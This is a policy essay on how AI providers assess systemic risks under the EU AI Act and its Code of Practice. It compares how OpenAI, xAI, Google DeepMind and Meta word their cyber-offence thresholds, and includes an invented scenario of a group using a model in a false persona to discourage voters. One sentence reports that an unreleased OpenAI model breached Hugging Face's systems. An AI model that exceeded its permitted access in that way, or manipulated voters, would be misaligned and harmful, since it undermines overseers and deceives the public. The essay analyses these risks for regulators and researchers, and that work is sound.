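# Systemic-risk assessment for general-purpose AI: specific risk scenarios and general formulas in providers' safety documents

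## What European law requires of a systemic-risk assessment

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. One chapter covers the large models on which companies build AI products, and a few of its articles apply only to the most capable models. The Act calls the companies that develop these most capable models "providers" and requires them to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks".

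Providers report their systemic-risk assessments in safety documents, some for the regulator and some for the public. In these documents, a provider can describe who might use its model to cause which harm, by which steps, and what test result would show that its assessment was wrong, or it can make statements general enough to apply to any company. How far the law allows such general statements depends on a few definitions and a voluntary code of practice.

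### Which models and which risks

Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude but not a program that only analyzes X-rays. The definition excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

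The extra duties apply only to some general-purpose models. Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the field advances. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. The amendments of July 2026 left the 10^25 figure unchanged. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate certain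 sexual material and simplified paperwork for smaller firms.

"Risk" in the Act means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(65) adds three conditions that make a risk systemic:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
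- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies and users that build on a model.

Bad tax advice from a chatbot to one person does not meet this test, because a much weaker model could cause the same harm and the harm does not spread beyond that person.

Article 55 sets four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level and their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement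 powers on 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The sequence in the Code

The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a provider should assess a risk, which Article 55 does not do. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues drafted the chapter, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has ten Commitments, most of them divided into numbered Measures.

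A full assessment under the Code is a repeating process. The provider first identifies its model's systemic risks and develops scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information (such as incident records and expert interviews), testing the model, working out the pathways from model to harm, estimating how probable and severe the harm would be, and monitoring the model after release.

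The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing its findings with the criteria in its Framework. These are chiefly risk tiers, measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The provider must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, the provider may proceed. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add mitigations, and return to risk identification.

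Signatories complete the full assessment process at least once before a model reaches the market. They repeat it when something materially undermines their earlier conclusion, such as a serious incident or a new tool that changes what the model can do. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training computation.

Four risks are compulsory. Samwald and colleagues call them "specified systemic risks", and every signatory must assess them for every model that the chapter covers:

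- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for people who want to build a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
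- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples of these five types include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider compiles a list of candidates, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It has much more discretion here than with the four specified risks, which it cannot drop and for which it must define tiers. For any other risk, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

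### Four documents and their readers

Providers' safety documents differ in what they cover and, more importantly, in who can read the full text. They look similar to outsiders, and people often use their names loosely.

| Document | What it covers | Who receives it unredacted | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The provider's standing method for all its models | The AI Office, within five business days of the provider's internal approval | A summary where the Code requires one, or more if the provider chooses |
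| Model Report | One model: risks, tests, mitigations and the reasons for going ahead | The AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market | A summary where the Code requires one |
| Published summary | A shortened Framework or Model Report | Nobody: it is the cut version, and the AI Office has the original | The summary itself |
| System card | One model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, as the provider presents them | Everyone, since the provider writes it for publication | The whole card |

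A signatory may black out parts of the Model Report it gives the AI Office only on the basis of national security law. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its justification for proceeding.

The requirement to publish a summary is weaker. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards, but the summary of a Model Report must still include a high-level description of the results and the mitigations.

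System cards come from industry practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic published them before the Code existed. A company may use its system card as a public summary, but the card and the Model Report are different documents. If a system card describes a risk only in general terms, outsiders can't infer that the Model Report does the same, because it may be far more specific or just as vague. Outside the company, the AI Office may be the only reader able to check.

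### What signing the Code is worth

The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

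Under the Act, following the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", although commentators sometimes write that it does. Article 40 gives that presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, while compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers the duties. Article 56, as adopted in 2024, provides for an assessment of whether a code is adequate and lets the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by a separate legal act, but neither creates a presumption that a given provider complies. The Code's first stated objective includes the reminder that adherence is not "conclusive evidence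 of compliance".

A presumption of conformity would oblige the Commission to show why a provider that had followed the text was nonetheless in breach. Without one, the Commission can find that a provider has not properly assessed a risk under Article 55 even if the provider has completed every Measure, for example because its assessment has all the right headings but little substance.

Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. In September 2026 the Commission's list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The list had 21 names besides xAI, compared with the 26 first signatories that Kroet (2025) reported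 for Euronews. The total means little, because many signatories are small firms and the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with frontier models.

News about the European code on labelling AI-generated content can easily be mistaken for news about the code on general-purpose AI. Meta accepted the labelling code in the summer of 2026, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. The more than 180 signatories in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) also signed the labelling code.

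A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that does. If it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Because it has not agreed to the Code's specific steps, the AI Office cannot hold it to Measure 2.2 or any other Measure as a commitment it has made.

### California's SB 53

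California law holds companies to their own commitments more directly. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false or misleading statements about these risks, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders something to enforce, but it probably also makes lawyers cautious, because a breach is much easier to prove when a company has published an exact threshold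 and response than when it has promised to "take appropriate measures".

### How much detail a scenario needs

The European Code is similarly vague at an early step of the assessment. Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they have identified, with an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment. It defines a systemic risk scenario as a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise, which adds little. One popular guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), paraphrases the Measure as a duty to construct "detailed" scenarios, though the Code sets no such standard.

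Other requirements are exact. A Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must report an incident within two days if their model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

There is a decent case for treating scenarios differently. If a rule required three scenarios per risk, providers would write three, whether the risk needed one or twenty. The Code also ties the required level of detail to the size of the risk, and its recitals call for reading it in light of its purpose. A regulator could therefore fairly say that one vague sentence about a grave risk falls short of what is "appropriate".

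Signatories must base their risk modelling on the scenarios, and their estimates of probability and severity must take that modelling into account. The scenarios also affect how much scrutiny a later model gets. A provider can avoid some duties, including the public summary, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and the provider must foresee no materially different scenario. A provider can more easily conclude that no scenario is materially different if the older model's scenarios were vague.

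The Code's contents list for the Model Report requires the results of risk identification and risk modelling, which should include the scenarios, but it never mentions scenarios by name. A signatory could therefore submit a sentence saying that malicious actors might misuse its model for large-scale cyberattacks as its scenario, without breaching any requirement in the Code on number or format. To object, the AI Office would have to explain why the sentence was an unsuitable basis for modelling and testing, and for that it would need an idea of what a usable scenario contains.

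## From a risk category to a risk scenario

Harmful manipulation is probably the hardest of the Code's four specified risks to turn into a scenario, because a manipulated electorate can look just like one that has changed its mind, whereas a cyberattack has a victim and a date. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, argues that collective harms from AI largely fall between legal categories, because EU rules mostly address technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals.

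The AI Act's rules on elections have a gap of this kind because they class AI systems as high-risk only if they are "intended" to influence elections. The European Partnership for Democracy points out in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) that intent is difficult to prove for a system with many uses. A general-purpose model has more uses than almost any other system, so its provider's assessment of manipulation as a systemic risk matters a lot.

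### Category, source, scenario and harm

Safety documents use the word "risk" for at least four things, and an assessment can go wrong when its author swaps one for another.

A single risk category can cover very different scenarios. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation includes both a foreign agency that messages millions of voters and a lobbyist who uses a model to manipulate one minister. A test that is informative about one may be useless for the other. Providers also define the category differently. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes it as altering thought and behaviour in "negative and deceptive ways". The Code's entry includes persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception, so it could cover a campaign that told voters nothing false.

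A risk source is a factor that could contribute to harm. The Code's appendix lists capabilities, which are what a model can do, such as persuade people, and propensities, which are what it tends to do, such as deceive people without being asked. It also lists affordances, which are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow, and contextual factors, such as the number of users. A model that doesn't tend to manipulate people may still do so very well on request, so a test of propensity can't replace a test of capability.

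Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. For example, the same persuasive skill could be used to discourage someone from voting or to convince a smoker to quit. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm.

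Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as "a logically ordered chain of events" that runs from one hazard or initiating event to one concrete harm. Harm here means damage to people or institutions, so a deceptive message isn't yet a harm, and neither is a model's failure to refuse to write one.

Other papers divide the same chain using different terms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the dangerous capability a "hazard", what happens an "event", and the damage a "consequence". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies ideas from safety engineering to frontier AI, similarly separates hazards from hazardous events, and finds it unclear which hazardous events an assessment of a frontier system should identify.

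The confusion affects how developers are graded. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers against the Code's categories, from B+ for Anthropic to F+ for Mistral. The tests it lists under harmful manipulation include one that asks a model who a given nationality's role models are, and one that gives the model a famous quotation attributed to the wrong author. These tests may reveal something about bias or accuracy. But without an account of how a wrong answer would help someone distort a population's beliefs, a better grade is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

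*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) relied on the project's experts to devise pathways from the Code's four risks to particular capabilities and propensities, because the Code doesn't provide that mapping. Another team could draw different pathways from the same one-sentence category and would then test for different things.

### What a usable scenario contains

Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that must already be in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where existing barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm. An assessment under the Code needs a few more details.

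The chain may start with an actor or only with a trigger. Chin notes that some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. For example, a loss-of-control scenario could start with a routine update that gives a model new permissions.

The scenario should also name the model version and its tools. In the Code's glossary, "model" can cover many versions with different tools and safeguards, including some with hardly any safeguards. A sentence about what "the model" might do therefore doesn't specify which version would do it.

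There should also be some observation that would count against the scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that predictions using words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify than numerical ones. The Code's entry on manipulation includes the phrase "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion". If a provider borrows that phrase to claim that its model does not significantly enhance these capabilities, hardly any experiment could contradict the claim.

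The setting in which people encounter a model's output was a main topic in March 2026 at the third meeting of the taskforce where signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office. The AI Office said that evaluations must measure properties relevant to a pathway to harm. By that standard, a high score for persuasive writing means little until the provider has described whom the writing would reach and how. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, sorted manipulation scenarios by context of exposure, meaning where people encounter a model's output. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a short account of the meeting, lists chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as examples.

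Experiments suggest that AI's persuasiveness depends heavily on context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than selected human experts with strong incentives. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued for a universal basic income during ordinary use. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the treatment group never encountered it. Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because participants whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many conversations with attempted persuasion but were no more persuaded.

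These results are compatible because they concern different scenarios. An assessor would probably overstate the danger from a covertly biased chatbot by relying only on the dialogue experiments, and could badly understate the danger from people who start the conversations themselves by relying only on the field experiment. Usage figures are also relevant to some scenarios and not others. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Those shares help estimate the scale of a scenario in which voters ask a chatbot for advice, but not one in which a group uses the model to write to voters who have never opened a chatbot.

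### An invented election scenario

The following scenario is invented. In the month before a national election, an organised group uses ordinary paid access to a provider's model to hold personalised conversations with voters in one member state and discourage them from voting.

The premise is plausible. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters and other members of the public. The Code's category covers this invented group and many others. Each part in the table narrows the case and gives a tester or regulator something to check.

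| Part | In the invented scenario | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or trigger | An organised group with a modest budget and no AI researchers | Whether the model helps people with this level of skill |
| Model version and tools | The version on sale to any paying customer, linked to a messaging service and a file of voter data | Whether the provider tested that version with comparable tools |
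| Setting of use | Private text conversations in the country's language, in which voters think they are talking to a fellow citizen | Whether persuasion works in that language, over several messages, on people who don't suspect a machine |
| Ordered steps | The group opens accounts, gets the model to play a false persona, reaches voters, weakens their intention to vote and keeps them at home | Where the chain breaks, if it does |
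| People harmed and scale | Voters who would otherwise have voted, and the whole electorate if enough of them stay away | Whether turnout falls, and how many conversations a noticeable fall would take |
| Safeguards that must fail | The provider's account checks, the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring and the messaging service's spam filters | Whether each safeguard stops this group |
| Observation against it | Voters who have had such conversations turn out at the same rate as similar voters who have not | Whether the provider should revise or drop the scenario |

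The actor affects the scenario's plausibility and also sets a minimum standard for testing. Under the Code's appendix on evaluations, testers must be at least as good at bringing out a model's abilities as the misuse actors in the scenario. If the scenario names no actor, nobody can tell whether the testers met that standard. For the invented group, testers would have to try the common tricks for getting around refusals, but they might not need to retrain the model.

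The detail "ordinary paid access" also affects which safeguards apply. If the group had stolen the model instead, it could run its own copy, free of the provider's account checks and monitoring. The main safeguard would then be the security of the provider's servers, so theft is a separate scenario even though the voters would receive the same messages.

The step from intention to action is easy to miss. A voter may agree that voting is pointless and still vote out of habit. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and behaviour separately because research in other domains had shown that effects on the two do not always match. Its conversations with AI lasted seven minutes on average and had sizeable effects on political behaviour. This makes the invented scenario more worrying, although the evidence doesn't apply to it directly. Persuading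 people to act may be harder or easier than persuading them not to, and study participants are more likely to keep talking than voters contacted by a stranger.

The table's last row gives one observation that would count against the scenario. Another would be that a much older, freely downloadable model kept just as many voters at home. The danger to the election would be real, but the provider could argue that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities and so fell outside the Act's definition of a systemic risk. To support that argument, the provider would need to compare the models on this particular task. A general statement that "similar tools are widely available" would not be enough.

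### How many scenarios, and how much detail

A provider could keep adding scenarios like this indefinitely. For cyberattacks alone, Murray and colleagues combine a scale of attackers (from hobbyists to the most capable states) with lists of targets and types of attack, and get 560 combinations. They remove the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those with historical precedents. They then look for cases where a language model would improve the quality of attacks, increase their number or make something new possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as still "nascent", but reports that this approach has been applied to nine cybersecurity risk models.

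Cutting 560 scenarios to nine is defensible if the nine represent the rest. One way to check this is to group scenarios by the steps they share. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real-world incidents to find representative attacks and then looked for "bottlenecks", steps that take at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. In the invented election scenario, a foreign agency and a domestic campaign firm would both need the model to keep up a false persona over many messages, so one good test of that step would inform both cases. It is therefore sensible to stop adding scenarios when another would add no new step, safeguard or level of skill to test.

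Fault trees, a technique from safety engineering, can help find scenarios. The analyst starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing synthetic media, human overseers failing to spot the fakes, targeted delivery to persuadable voters and amplification by a platform's algorithms. Each combination of causes that would produce the harm, but would not if any one of them were removed, could become a separate scenario.

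The provider still chooses which scenarios to keep and has an incentive to leave out inconvenient ones, so the AI Office is commissioning its own. Its tender for technical help, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has six lots, five of which each cover one area of risk, such as harmful manipulation. The contractor for each of these five must run workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year programme of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. With its own scenarios, the AI Office could ask a provider why an important one is missing.

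More detail can improve a risk estimate or distort it. Murray and colleagues find that smaller steps are easier to estimate and closer to what benchmarks measure. But with each split, the modeller has to include some routes and leave out others, and experts who estimate the steps separately may be imagining different events. Every added condition also makes a scenario less likely, so a provider could make the risk look close to zero by describing a very unusual group. Estimating the risk for the whole family of cases that the scenario represents avoids this problem.

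Security is a stronger reason to withhold detail. A step-by-step account of a biological attack could help an attacker, and so could the invented election scenario if it included the wording that gets past a model's refusals or the volume of messages that triggers an alarm. This justifies removing those details from the public version, but not making the scenario vague in the Model Report that goes to the AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly holds that companies should publish their risk models with potentially dangerous information redacted. A redacted version of the election scenario could keep the actor, the setting, the order of the steps and the harm.

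Fixed scenarios can also lead a provider to miss risks that nobody has thought of, because testers tend to find only the risks on their list. The Code partly addresses this by requiring evaluations to include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a set script. Data from real use can help after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office presented analysis of model usage as a complement to tests before release. For example, if such monitoring found unofficial "polling helplines" run on a provider's model, the provider could write a scenario about them for its next assessment, although some voters would already have called them by then.

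Some risks may not suit the format. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. They do intend it for harmful manipulation, and a manipulation campaign before an election has a clear enough beginning and end. A slow decline in people's trust in anything they read would be much harder to write as one chain of events, and a provider that assessed only campaigns would miss it.

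### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

Under the Code's lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, the provider compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the provider can skip independent external evaluations of that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates of its Model Report.

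The provider must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have been through a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The new model must pass the tests on benchmarks and scenarios, and the provider must know of no other difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

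Benchmarks alone could miss important changes in risk. Suppose the provider in the invented scenario releases a successor with identical benchmark scores that costs far less to run. If the provider's old scenario was "malicious actors could use the model to manipulate voters", that sentence also describes the successor, and the provider can report that nothing has changed. The detailed version specifies a group with a modest budget and the number of conversations needed to affect turnout. The same budget now buys many more conversations, so the provider would have to consider whether the scenario is materially different. The condition about other known differences might also cover the change, but only if the provider has worked out that price matters to the harm.

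Providers may never have written scenarios under the Code for reference models from before July 2025. In that case, the provider has to reconstruct the old model's scenarios before it can compare them with the new model's. The provider must justify any use of the lighter rules in its Model Report, which gives the AI Office a reason to ask for both sets of scenarios. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped under those rules.

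## Telling specific risk descriptions from general formulas

Readers who never see the full Model Report have to judge a provider by its published Framework and system cards. A risk statement is a general formula if it would be just as true of another provider or model.

Five tests help distinguish a general formula from a specific description: substitution, refutation, decision, measurement and commitment. Each is sometimes wrong, so a failed test is a reason to read more closely but does not settle the question.

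### Five tests and where they mislead

The substitution test replaces the company's or model's name with a competitor's. If the sentence is just as true afterwards, readers have learned nothing about this model. OpenAI and xAI already use some of the same sentences. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models". xAI (2026) uses the same words after its own name in its Framework of 30 June 2026. The two companies also share, word for word, two sentences on residual risk, the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. Both write that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", although OpenAI sets out tiers for three of its four categories and xAI sets out none.

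Companies can have innocent reasons for using the same wording. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, mainly from the Code. Companies that start from the same template or the same law will write similar sentences. Some wording should also be shared. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the industry body's members on core cyber thresholds, and common thresholds would not serve their purpose if each company wrote its own. Substitution therefore works better on claims about a model than on definitions of a threshold.

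Weak claims can also pass the test. In its Framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) cited its monitoring of public conversations with Grok on the social network X as a way to catch risks. Few competitors could copy that sentence, but the monitoring is unlikely to catch people planning a cyberattack, since they would probably not do so in public replies.

To apply the refutation test, a reader asks what result would show the statement to be false. If no result would, the provider's evaluations can't support the statement either, because it would be consistent with any finding. The sentence about "appropriate safety mitigations" also fails this test, because even after a serious incident the company could say that its mitigations had been appropriate given what it knew.

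Honest admissions of doubt are also hard to prove wrong, even when they are specific. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its own scale, in an upcoming model called Astra. Hardly any test result could have proved that wrong, because OpenAI was describing the limits of its evidence. Readers still learned which model, danger and threshold OpenAI was worried about.

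The decision test concerns what the provider would do differently if the result changed. A threshold has little use if the company does the same thing on both sides of it. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause appears to be a response to the threshold, but that may not be the only reason for it. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

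A provider can pass the decision test by promising drastic action under a condition that will rarely be met. In its first Framework, Meta promised to stop development if its mitigations failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' risk management, quotes this condition in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A model no longer meets the condition once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one. A company may also act without having promised to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it to.

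A full measurement has a quantity, a method and a baseline. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical threats has an unusually clear baseline, because it compares the help a novice gets from the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. But a statement can have all three and still offer little reassurance. In December 2025, xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI did not explain how that threshold related to people losing control of a model.

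Numbers can also be ambiguous. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI's overall capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic issued a new version to explain that it meant the first.

Finally, the commitment test is whether the text names a person or body that must act and a deadline for acting. Providers accept deadlines most readily for paperwork. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but it sets no comparable deadline for responding to a dangerous test result.

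A strict deadline can also make testing worse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities during a test. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A reader who only counted missed deadlines would have penalized the company for taking the time to improve its tests.

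### Cyber offence in the providers' own words

The Code requires every signatory to assess cyber offence, so providers' passages on it are fairly easy to compare. The table applies the tests to one passage from each provider, except xAI, which has two. The decision and commitment columns also reflect the rest of each provider's Framework. Google DeepMind's passage comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Meta's comes from the first version of its Framework, as SaferAI quotes it.

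| Provider and version | Passage on cyber offence | Substitution | Refutation | Decision | Measurement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, undated | Top tier: a model "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Not suitable: a threshold | Pass | Partly: no set response to this tier | Fail: no test, score or baseline | Partly: named bodies, but deadlines only for reports and reviews |
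| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not suitable: a threshold | Fail: "sufficient" has no definition | Partly: a security level and a safety case, with exceptions | Partly: a baseline only | Partly: before release, by an unnamed body |
| Meta, first version, February 2025 (in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Not suitable: a threshold | Pass | Partly: stops development, but only for a unique danger | Partly: black-market prices as a baseline | Partly: a leadership team decides |
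| xAI, 30 December 2025 | "xAI's models remain below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional" | Pass | Pass | Partly: explains why refusals are enough for now | Partly: a method and a baseline, but no score | Fail: no person or date |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | "utilizes a set of benchmarks to evaluate its models for cyber capabilities" | Fail | Fail | Fail: lists measures it "may" take | Fail | Partly: a yearly assessment, by nobody in particular |
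| Mistral | No published Framework at the time of SaferAI's study | – | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI's top cyber tier is the most alarming description and also one of the easiest to check, because someone could demonstrate the capability it describes. To reach it, a model must produce zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, for many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but names no test or score that would place a model in one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the company's older and separate framework, similarly calls that framework's second-highest cyber threshold "pretty vague".

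Google DeepMind's threshold is close to circular. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker, compared with a world without generative AI. The company treats uplift as "sufficient" if it is enough to cause severe harm, but the threshold includes no way to recognise sufficient uplift before the harm occurs.

The company gives more specific reasons for the security level it recommends. It expects automated cyber defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and concludes that the benefits of stronger protection would probably not justify the harm to innovation. An expert could dispute this reasoning and say what evidence would settle the disagreement.

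Meta's first Framework describes an attack on a company network with up-to-date software and multi-factor login. A model would have to break in and achieve a goal such as ransom, entirely automatically, either in a short time or for much less than the black-market price. Meta did not specify the time or the price, so the measurement is incomplete, but a tester would know what kind of network to build.

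Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the undated second version, now requires only that a model "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, so a model can meet this test even if a competitor's model is equally dangerous. Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level before mitigations, and one or the other decides whether to approve it for deployment.

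In December 2025, xAI cited independent assessments in which its models had to find and chain together many exploits, and concluded that it could rely on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. Six months later, it had replaced this reasoning with three paragraphs about "strict benchmarking", filters and monitoring.

xAI does admit more danger in the newer text, writing that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running attacks. It may have dropped the comparison with a human professional because it was no longer true. If so, that was worth saying, but xAI doesn't explain the change in the new Framework.

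The AI Office may hold an unpublished Framework from Mistral, so Mistral's row is not evidence that the company has no risk assessment.

### Long passages with numbers and short ones without

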